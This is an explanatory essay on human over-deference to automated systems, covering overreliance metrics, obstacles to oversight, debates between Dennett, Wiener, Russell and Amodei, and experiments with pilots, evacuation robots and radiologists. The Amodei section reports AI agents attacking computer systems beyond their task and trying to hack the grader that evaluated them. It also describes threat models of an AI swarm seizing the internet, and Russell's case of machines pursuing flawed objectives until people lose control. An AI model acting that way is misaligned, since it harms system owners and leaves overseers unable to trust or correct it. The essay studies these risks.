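# Human Over-Deference to Autonomous Systems: Can People Still Second-Guess Machines?

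## What over-deference is and how to measure it

Over-deference to automated systems occurs when a person accepts a machine's output or action despite having reason, or a duty, to question it. Thom Hawkins, who works on artificial intelligence and data strategy for the US Army, gives an example in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His mother took a paperback to the register, and the cashier told her it cost over a thousand dollars. When she said this was absurd, the cashier shrugged and pointed to the price on the monitor. Hawkins remarks that the cashier's job was to scan the book and report the price, not to question the computer.

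The stakes are higher than in the paperback example when a police officer interprets a computed risk score, or when a programmer decides to let an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps) continue with a plan that looks odd. Hawkins thinks people ceding control in this way is a more immediate danger than machines overwhelming them, though others worry more about the machines. The opposite mistake, overruling a machine that was right, also does harm.

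Researchers mostly write "overreliance" and define it by results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes accepting incorrect advice as overreliance and rejecting correct advice as underreliance. Over-deference is slightly different because it depends on what the person had reason to do. An officer whose job is to open the file, but who signs off a risk score without doing so, has over-deferred even if the score is correct. A patient who trusts a faulty pump's reading, with no means of knowing better, has not over-deferred. Experimenters can count accepted errors far more easily than they can judge what somebody ought to have doubted, so most of the numbers in this field measure overreliance.

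Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over information that contradicts it. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked. The two overlap, and one theory traces both to where people direct their attention, but a biased person may see the contrary evidence and discount it, while a complacent person has stopped looking. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias has produced in aviation and similar work. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice, as the cashier did. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a dangerous pair of drugs because the prescribing software raised no alert. Omission errors are harder to trace afterwards because the record contains no bad advice that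 anybody followed.

### The four outcomes, and why agreement proves nothing

An override is a human decision that replaces or stops the machine's. Every case has one of four outcomes, because the machine can be right or wrong and the person can accept or override its decision. Three rates determine how often each outcome occurs. The machine error rate, *e*, is the share of cases in which the machine is wrong. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of the machine's errors that the person notices and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the person overrides.

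| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Correct acceptance: (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) | False override: (1 − *e*)*f* |
| **Machine wrong** | Missed error: *e*(1 − *d*) | Corrected error: *ed* |

The rate of agreement is the sum of the left-hand column, so it counts successes and failures together. Spain's VioGén system shows how little one can infer from it. VioGén scores the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again, and police officers may change the score. They keep it in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials confirmed roughly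 the same figure.

Eticas takes officers' 95% agreement with VioGén to mean that the police leave the decision to an algorithm. That may be true, but the agreement rate alone can't show it, because the same rate is consistent with very different levels of oversight. If VioGén is wrong in 5% of cases and officers overrule exactly those, agreement is 95% and officers catch every error. If they instead overrule one case in twenty at random, agreement is still 95%, but nineteen out of twenty errors get through. Agreement is also 95% if the system is wrong in 20% of cases and officers catch a quarter of its errors without overturning any correct scores.

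Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on later outcomes. According to The Star, Spain's Interior Ministry reports that about 8% of the women the algorithm placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, have reported further harm. Those figures help assess the scores, though low risk never meant no risk. To judge the officers, we would want to compare the rate of later harm in cases where they kept the score with the rate in cases where they changed it. Even that comparison would need care, because a raised score brings protection, which may prevent the harm that would have shown the officer was right.

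Agreement is also a flawed measure because a person who agrees with a machine may not have relied on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counts of accepted and rejected advice don't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already thought the same. Laboratory studies usually address this by having people answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them revise. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used this design. Researchers can then infer reliance when the first answer and the advice differ, though *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that they can't when the two match.

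*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of this kind, found that people rejected correct advice more often than they deferred to wrong advice. It pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, people initially disagreed with correct advice, and they adopted it in only 34% of those. In another 13% of all cases, they initially disagreed with wrong advice, and they kept their own correct answer in 80% of those. People therefore rejected correct advice in about 14% of all cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in under 3%.

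How strongly this result counts against the theory that people defer too much depends on the scoring. In roughly a tenth of cases, the person must have made the same mistake as the machine before seeing its output. The older scoring method, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, counts these cases as over-reliance too if the person ends up accepting the wrong output. If most people stuck with the shared mistake, the over-reliance figure rises to about 12% or 13%, nearly as high as the share of cases in which people rejected good advice. Having to commit to an answer first may also make people more likely to stick to it, whereas an officer who opens a file with the score already on the screen can't form an answer before seeing the machine's.

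A good checker overrides the machine often when it is wrong (high *d*) and rarely when it is right (low *f*). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses a distinction from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence they demand before overriding. Two analysts can be equally accurate with different criteria, one accepting more wrong outputs and the other overriding more right ones. A general instruction to be more suspicious lowers the criterion, so it tends to raise both *d* and *f*. Only better sensitivity raises *d* without also raising *f*.

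### Five reasons why a person cannot second-guess a machine

A low catch rate does not show why people missed the errors, and different causes call for different remedies. Human oversight gives a named person the task of monitoring a system and, in principle, the ability to correct or stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that this works only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The first three conditions concern whether the person can intervene, and the last concerns whether they will. In practice, the first three divide into five obstacles.

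One is inattention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They classify this as a matter of self-control, which is fair because the overseer can intervene and knows what intervening would do, but is thinking about something else.

Lost skill is a different problem because paying attention doesn't fix it. A doctor who no longer reads scans unaided may study the machine's wrong answer carefully and still miss the error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation erodes the skills people need to serve as its backup.

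Reviewers can also lack the information they need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues, which must be accessible, observable and timely. Even a skilled and alert reviewer has no cues to find when shown a score of 7 and none of the facts behind it. Hawkins adds that even experts cannot understand the inner workings of some AI systems, so ordinary users could not follow them even with unlimited time.

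People usually have limited time to check a machine's recommendation, which is a separate obstacle to second-guessing it. Hawkins gives the example of a military commander. Armies want AI to shorten the cycle from observing to acting, and every second they cut leaves the commander less time to work out whether the recommendation makes sense.

Finally, a person may see the error in time but have no real authority to act on it. Sterz and colleagues call such a person's choices "pseudo-options", and give the examples of a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. Polish job centres came close to this. Between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, they used a system that scored unemployed people from a computer-based interview, sorted them into three profiles and used the profiles to decide what help they got. Frontline staff conducted the interview,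 but the rules made it difficult to change anyone's profile afterwards, according to an article published by the Berlin research institute HIIG.

A remedy has to match the cause of the failure, since training does not help a clerk whom the rules forbid to override the machine, and a working stop button does not help an operator who cannot tell that anything is wrong. The distinction between being unable and being unwilling to correct a machine is also not always clear. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, people corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, though they were able to make that effort. The cashier with the thousand-dollar paperback had enough attention, skill, information and time, but lacked the authority to charge another price, or perhaps just the wish to.

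### What a human check is worth

Suppose all of these obstacles are gone, or at least that *d* is respectable. Whether the check improves matters is still an open question, and some arithmetic helps. Alone, the machine is right in a share 1 − *e* of cases. With a person checking, the right answers are those that the machine got right and the person left alone, plus those that the machine got wrong and the person corrected:

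(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ed*

Subtracting 1 − *e* gives the change in accuracy that the check brings about:

***ed* − (1 − *e*)*f***

The formula assumes that every override of an error yields the right answer and every false override yields a wrong one. This is always true for yes-or-no questions. When there are many possible answers, a person may replace one wrong answer with another, which makes the check less useful.

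If a machine is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors and gives 950 right answers. A checker who catches half of the errors (*d* = 50%) and wrongly overturns one right answer in fifty (*f* = 2%) would correct 25 errors and spoil 19 right answers, a net gain of six cases. If the machine improved until it was wrong in only 1% of cases, the same checker, with *d* and *f* unchanged, would correct 5 errors and spoil about 20 right answers.

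| Machine error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy, machine alone | Accuracy with check | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 19 | 95.0% | 95.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | 99.0% | 97.5% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 20 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 40 |

The check raises accuracy only when *e* is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 3.8% for this checker, and lowers it when *e* is below that. However accurate the machine becomes, the two together cannot exceed 98%, because the person still makes 2% of its correct results wrong.

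As a machine improves, the same checker can lower average accuracy and still be worth having against rare, serious errors, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally and they rarely do equal harm. The last column shows how many times worse a missed error must be than a false override for the check to break even. At a 1% error rate, it must be about four times worse. That is a low bar for a system like VioGén, if a missed error leaves a woman in danger and a false override gives her protection she turns out not to need. A false override can also be the more harmful mistake, as when a pilot dismisses a correct warning of high ground ahead.

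Checking also takes time, which the formula leaves out. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes an experiment on AI reviewers in which one lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only when the error rate exceeds 4.5%, even if the checker misses nothing.

People's measured values of *d* and *f* can be much less favorable than 50% and 2%. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial face-recognition software had matched, or would match at a given security setting, some of them falsely. The volunteers caught about 91% of false matches from the loosest setting and 79% from the strictest. (The claim in the paper's discussion that detection fell by more than half contradicts its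 own figures; the share of *missed* errors more than doubled.) But they also rejected, or were unsure about, 33% of the true matches. By the formula, the volunteers would improve accuracy only if more than a quarter of the software's matches were false.

The 33% figure is probably too harsh for everyday use. Edakoth and colleagues deliberately picked hard pairs, counted "not sure" as a rejection, and showed each volunteer three pairs of different people for every true match, which may have nudged volunteers towards answering "different". The volunteers also didn't know what the software had decided. If they had, they might have caught fewer of its errors.

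The drop from 91% to 79% matters more for the argument. A stricter setting lets fewer false matches through, and those that remain are the pairs that look most alike to both people and software. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse at stricter settings than they could test. The table above holds *d* at 50% while the machine improves. If the errors that remain after each improvement are also the hardest for people to see, *d* falls along with *e*, and the cost ratio needed to justify the check rises faster than the table shows.

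## The argument over which danger is greater

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 2015 essay for Edge, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, that fear of very clever machines distracts people from the danger of trusting stupid ones. The "singularity" is the supposed moment when AI surpasses its makers and takes over the world. Wiener, Russell and Amodei, discussed below, think there is good reason to fear capable machines. Both sides make claims about what happens when people stop checking machines, and their arguments overlap more than Dennett's title suggests.

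### Clueless machines with too much authority

Dennett argued that people were putting civilisation on autopilot through a series of choices that nobody would criticise individually. A calculator does long sums faster than a person with paper and is almost perfectly reliable. There is no point in memorising train timetables that a phone can show, and a GPS unit keeps track of a driver's position better than the driver does. Because each handover to a machine makes "good local sense", people never reach one that gives them a reason to stop.

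Dennett did not object to delegating mental drudgery to machines, as long as people did not deceive themselves about what the machines understand and kept their own skills from decaying. He doubted that they would manage either. People have credited programs with too much understanding since Eliza, an early chatbot, and it is hard to keep a machine's limits in mind when it is useful every day. They therefore ask it to do more than its designers intended and believe the results when they shouldn't. As they come to depend on it, they also lose the ability to cope without it. Dennett thought that if the internet crashed, the panic could destroy society within days. He concluded that the real danger is "basically clueless" machines with authority far beyond their competence.

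Dennett granted that deference is sometimes right. If a diagnostic system such as IBM's Watson turned out to be better than human experts, he wrote, doctors would have a moral obligation to use its results, and one who defied it would be "asking for a malpractice suit". (Watson was a poor candidate. By 2019 the website Mind Matters was pointing readers to a podcast on why it had flopped in medicine.)

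This concession limits his warning to machines whose performance does not justify their authority, but it also shows how a sensible rule can keep people from correcting a good machine's mistakes. A system that is right more often than doctors is still wrong about some patients. A doctor may have good reason to think her patient is one of them because she knows of a symptom that nobody entered in the record. If overruling the system exposes her to a lawsuit, she may not feel free to correct the error, even though she has the skill and information to do so.

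In 2019, the economist Gary Smith reached much the same conclusion as Dennett in *Computers’ Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous*, published by Mind Matters. To show how a program can be misled by data, he invented 1,000 people, assigned heart attacks to half of them, and used random numbers for their spending in 100 categories. By chance, the people without heart attacks had "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products. Some such pattern was almost certain to appear, because a test that wrongly flags 5% of meaningless differences will flag about five categories in 100. A person would reject the idea that paper towels protect the heart. A program with no understanding of hearts or paper towels would treat the pattern as meaningful, and people can't reject the pattern if they can't see how the program reached its answer.

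Smith also describes a company that tested several web-page colours in nearly 100 countries. It concluded that British customers would buy more if their page were teal instead of blue, made the change, and saw sales fall. With so many countries, some colour was bound to beat the others somewhere by chance. The computer had reported a real difference in the numbers, but the company mistook it for a fact about British shoppers.

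### Machines that outrun their overseers

Dennett called the AI of his day "a mindless slave". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), had compared machines to slaves 55 years earlier to make nearly the opposite point. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that people want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them and to obey, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have dominated their masters.

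Wiener argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it and must therefore always remain open to correction. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

Most of Wiener's case concerns speed, however, and would hold even if machines were no cleverer than people. People may not understand what a fast machine is doing until long after it has finished, when criticism is no longer any use. Being able to stop the machine does not solve this, because they also need to know when to stop it. Wiener compared their position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about his position, so he cannot stand. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum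 output. Its owner can stop production at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have.

The delay is most dangerous when the machine has the wrong purpose. In a story Wiener retells, a man wishes on a magic monkey's paw for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games could similarly win on points while sacrificing national survival. He concluded that if people can't interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they want.

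Too little time or information can keep people from checking a machine effectively, so this early warning about powerful machines is largely about oversight. Wiener also did not expect machines to make life easy for the people in charge of them. In a later passage that The Marginalian (2019) reproduces, he warned that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us.

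Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has developed the point about wrong purposes into a general theory. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes the problem of control as how to keep absolute power over machines more powerful than ourselves. He explains why this is hard in *If We Succeed* (2022). Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective and leave it to find the actions that achieve it. This works for a board game, where the objective is to win. Russell argues that in the real world nobody can completely and correctly specify everything people care about, and that the more capable a machine is, the more damage it does by pursuing an incomplete objective. It may even take steps in advance to ensure it achieves the objective, at which point people could lose control altogether. All of this could happen even if the machine had no consciousness or ill will.

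Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which makes them more deferential and easier to control. But if such a machine learns what people want from their corrections, it will learn very little from a person who approves everything. Russell also worries about people becoming passive. In an interview, *The flaws that make today’s AI architecture unsafe*, he cites E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which everyone is looked after and nobody has a useful job, and asks what kind of culture would produce adults who keep their curiosity and autonomy.

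Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks people may soon be unable to keep up with the AI they oversee. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process that could move faster than people can understand and control the results. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries, based on his own judgement, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars'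 worth of damage.

Amodei's answer is to slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Among other steps, he wants each leading developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Although his alarm is about machines, much of his proposal is meant to give people more time and information to check them.

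How much time they need is in dispute. In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic instead offered to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic has confidentially submitted draft papers for a possible public share offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

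### Losing control without a rogue machine

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no machine disobeyed them and no user misjudged one. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people in order to function. In the United States, pay for labour is around 60% of GDP, and consumer spending, which depends largely on wages, is around 70%. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded states, governments would have much less reason to care what citizens wanted.

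Competition drives the change. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage against rivals that let AI systems decide, and may not survive. Firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the handover harder to avoid. Companies that profit from the handover can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people who have lost economic power to defend themselves through politics. People might remain rich even as the economy served their wishes less. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems had outcompeted them.

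This problem is harder than the one Dennett describes. The people in his essay delegate because each step looks sensible, and understanding the machine better might stop them. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who could see exactly where the process was heading and would delegate anyway, because those who refuse lose out to those who don't. Teaching managers to be more sceptical of AI would not remove that competitive pressure.

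*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, accepts that competition could push most people aside but doubts that it would push everyone aside. Wages may disappear, but people will still own capital and can have AI invest it. Power would then be concentrated in a small group of owners and officials. The critique argues that this group would probably lose control only if AI were misaligned, meaning that it did not do what they wanted. Its rough guess is that scenarios where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The critique also questions whether handing over decisions is a loss at all. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so, as in Dennett's point about the doctor, a society could make a grave mistake by refusing to hand control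 to an aligned AI that would decide better.

Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that formal ownership is not the same as control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends it. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and someone who lives entirely on capital has no wages to fall back on if the state stops. However, English kings lost their power in open conflict, when Parliament's side executed Charles I and a later revolt drove out James II, so their history may be a better guide to a violent takeover than to a gradual one.

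In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite in that way. He sees no reason to think that AI systems would collude against people either, and expects checks and balances to last. His point about collusion only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, who do not assume any. They argue that rivalry between firms and between states pushes people out, so many competing AI systems could make matters worse.

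Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes the danger worse and none leads people to notice it, organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape the policies and opinions that resistance would depend on. Neither side can yet show which force would be stronger. Amodei's call to slow down, and Häggström's complaint that it doesn't go far enough, are at least signs that some people are pushing back.

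### Are the machines still clueless?

Dennett's premise concerns competence, since he thought it beside the point whether Watson could really think. The description "clueless in almost all regards" is wrong for the leading AI systems of 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that such systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading developers. He sells these systems, so his word should not settle the matter, but the July cyberattacks are further evidence, because a clueless program could not have carried them out.

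Smith's evidence is also out of date. He thought computers struggled to work out what "it" means when someone cannot cut down a tree with an axe because "it is too thick". Ordinary chatbots now handle such sentences easily. But many of the systems used to make decisions about people are nothing like a modern chatbot. A statistical risk score of the kind Spanish police use for domestic violence combines numbers without any concept of what a threat is, and Smith's warning about coincidences applies to such scores as much as it did in 2019.

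Much of Dennett's argument applies even to the most capable systems. It requires only that people give a machine more authority than its competence warrants, which can happen even when the machine is brilliant at many things. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged". At the time of their report, leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Those weaknesses may not last, but the problem remains as long as there are others like them. We can safely assume that a person who solves olympiad problems can also count the apples in a photograph. The same assumption about a machine may be false, and its success at the harder task makes people less likely to check.

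The worry about people losing skills also applies to machines that perform well. If anything, a better machine leaves people fewer occasions to practise, though how much skill they lose is an empirical question.

Dennett's argument fails where it claims that the danger comes from clueless machines and not from intelligent ones. As Russell warns, a machine that is competent in many fields can pursue a wrong objective effectively. And Dennett himself would have told people to use such a machine's results wherever it is more reliable than they are.

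### How the dangers multiply

A simple formula shows how these arguments fit together. Let *e* be the machine error rate and *d* the catch rate, as before, and let *L* be the average loss from an error that nobody catches. Then, leaving aside the cost of false overrides:

**expected harm per case = *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L***

Russell's argument is partly about *e*, if doing what people told it to do but not what they wanted counts as a machine's error. Wiener's point about speed is about *d*, since people must notice an error before they can catch it. Dennett argues that people give a machine work it does badly, lose the ability to notice its errors, and let more depend on the result, so his argument involves all three factors.

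These factors can move in opposite directions as machines improve. The table uses invented numbers, with losses in arbitrary units.

| | Error rate (*e*) | Share of errors missed (1 − *d*) | Loss per uncaught error (*L*) | Expected harm per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak machine, careful checker | 10% | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| Better machine, less careful checker | 2% | 80% | 1 | 16 |
| Better machine with more authority | 2% | 80% | 5 | 80 |

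The better machine makes a fifth as many errors. People trust it more and catch a smaller share of them, but on the same work it still does much less harm. If people then trust it with decisions in which each uncaught error does five times as much harm, the total harm is greater than it was with the weak machine. In this example, slightly more than tripling *L* cancels out the gain in accuracy. This outcome isn't inevitable, because a more capable machine may also explain its decisions better or flag its uncertainty, which would raise *d*.

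Because the factors multiply, people who fear powerful machines have more reason to care about human checking. Suppose training raises the catch rate from 20% to 60%, which halves the share of errors missed. That prevents 8 units of harm per 1,000 cases in the second row of the table and 40 in the third. If people catch almost nothing, safety depends almost entirely on how often the machine goes wrong and how much harm it can do.

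The formula is harder to use than it looks, partly because *L* is the average loss from the errors that get through, which may be very different from the average loss from all errors. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors, of which 99 cause 1 unit of harm each and one causes 1,000. A checker who catches the 99 small errors but misses the large one has a catch rate of 99%, yet the remaining harm is 1,000 units. By Wiener's argument, this pattern may be common where machines act quickly and irreversibly, because errors there are both very harmful and hard to stop.

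The catch rate depends on the machine as well as the person. According to Amodei, the agents in the July incident tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. An agent that interferes with the check on its own work can lower *d* no matter how attentive its overseers are.

Dennett's complaint about distraction could still be right about priorities. Money and attention are limited, and a pound spent on keeping doctors' skills sharp might prevent more or less harm than a pound spent on making advanced AI controllable. To find out, we would need to know how much doctors' skills and the controllability of AI can each be changed, and at what cost.

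## Experiments with cockpit aids, robots and medical images

Experimenters can measure how often people catch a machine's errors because they plant the errors themselves and know what evidence each person had. Much of this research began in flight simulators. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots a simulated engine fire, and for some of them an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots followed that advice even though other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. Some pilots evidently misread an emergency without automated advice, so the automated checklist explains only the difference of 50 percentage points between the groups.

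In another trial, described by Aviation Today, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine because of the message, without checking for the other signs. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

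### A flight task with and without an aid

Both results concern moments when the aid was wrong, so neither shows whether an aid does more harm than good. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this question in 1999 by comparing people with and without an aid over a whole session. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 undergraduates each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button.

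Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a false instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events: correct responses | 83.0 | 71.9 |
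| 6 events on which the aid was silent: noticed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid gave a false instruction: handled correctly | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. They also obeyed 65% of its false instructions. Yet they scored five points higher overall, because the aid helped them with about 11 ordinary events and cost them about six others. (The "about 6" in the table comes from subtracting the other scores from the total.)

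By these figures, the aid added about 13 correct responses per 100 events when it was right and removed about 52 per 100 when it was wrong. If people kept treating it the same way, it would stop being useful once it erred in more than about 20% of events. They probably wouldn't, because they would have a strong reason to look at the gauges if it failed that often. This calculation also leaves out how serious each error would be.

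On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not defer because they thought it was infallible. But students who thought it gave more false instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (This comes from Skitka's table of correlations; her discussion states the opposite.) The errors were also more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, and this link was strongest for obeying false instructions.

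Skitka tested whether a colleague would take back some of the responsibility that people pass to a machine, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student was the pilot and the other helped to monitor the display while doing multiplication problems. Having a second person made no significant difference to how often participants missed events or obeyed false instructions. Training that explained these errors reduced obedience to false instructions but not missed events. The co-pilots had other work, as real co-pilots do, so the experiment does not rule out that someone who only monitored the display would help.

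### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) used artificial smoke and fire alarms to make participants feel that they might be in danger, unlike students tested at a desktop computer. Each participant first followed a robot to a room, and for half of them it took a roundabout route. The alarm then went off, and the participants came out to find smoke in the corridor and the robot pointing to an unfamiliar exit. They could follow it or leave by the door they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had just led along the roundabout route.

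The participants may have had sensible reasons to follow the robot. A robot presented as an emergency guide might well have information about the fire that a visitor lacks, and the exit it pointed to was not obviously wrong. Some participants may also have guessed that a university would not expose them to a real fire. In smaller follow-up trials, however, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said the team had set out to ask whether people would trust rescue robots, but he now thought it might be more important to ask how to prevent people from trusting the robots too much.

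### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Unlike the participants in the robot experiment, who had no training in evacuating buildings, radiologists are trained to read mammograms. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training kept them from accepting wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, but the experimenters deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

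| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others, but in those cases they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. There were only five of them, so the exact figure is uncertain. The table also compares only right and wrong AI suggestions, with no results for reading without AI. Radiologists disagree about ratings when working alone too, so deference to the AI may not explain every mistake in the last column.

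In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 participants, nearly all of them practising pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants assessed the same images again with a working AI system that made natural errors. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

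For a patient, however, which side of a threshold an estimate falls on can matter more than how close it is to the truth. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and below that level the test may miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues therefore also counted how often an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. In 560 assisted readings, the AI led the expert from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. On this count, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average.

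Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias. The figure seems low partly because it is a share of all assisted readings, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff for five of the 20 images, and the experts had been right about those images 80% of the time when working alone. The AI would then have had 112 chances to overturn a correct judgement, and would have done so in about a third of them. A 7% rate of automation bias is therefore compatible with quite a low catch rate. The 7% is also in line with the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from an earlier review of studies across medicine.

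Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day may say 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that read the images twice unaided, which would have shown how often this happens. Such variation can't explain all the changes, because the estimates in these 38 cases were wrong by an average of 24 percentage points.

The same gap makes it hard to tell how well the experts distinguished good advice from bad. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in the expert's final estimate when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference probably reflects good judgement. But the AI was most likely to be closer when the expert's first estimate had been unusually poor, and a second look would tend to improve such an estimate even without help. That improvement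 would move the estimate towards the AI's figure and count as reliance.

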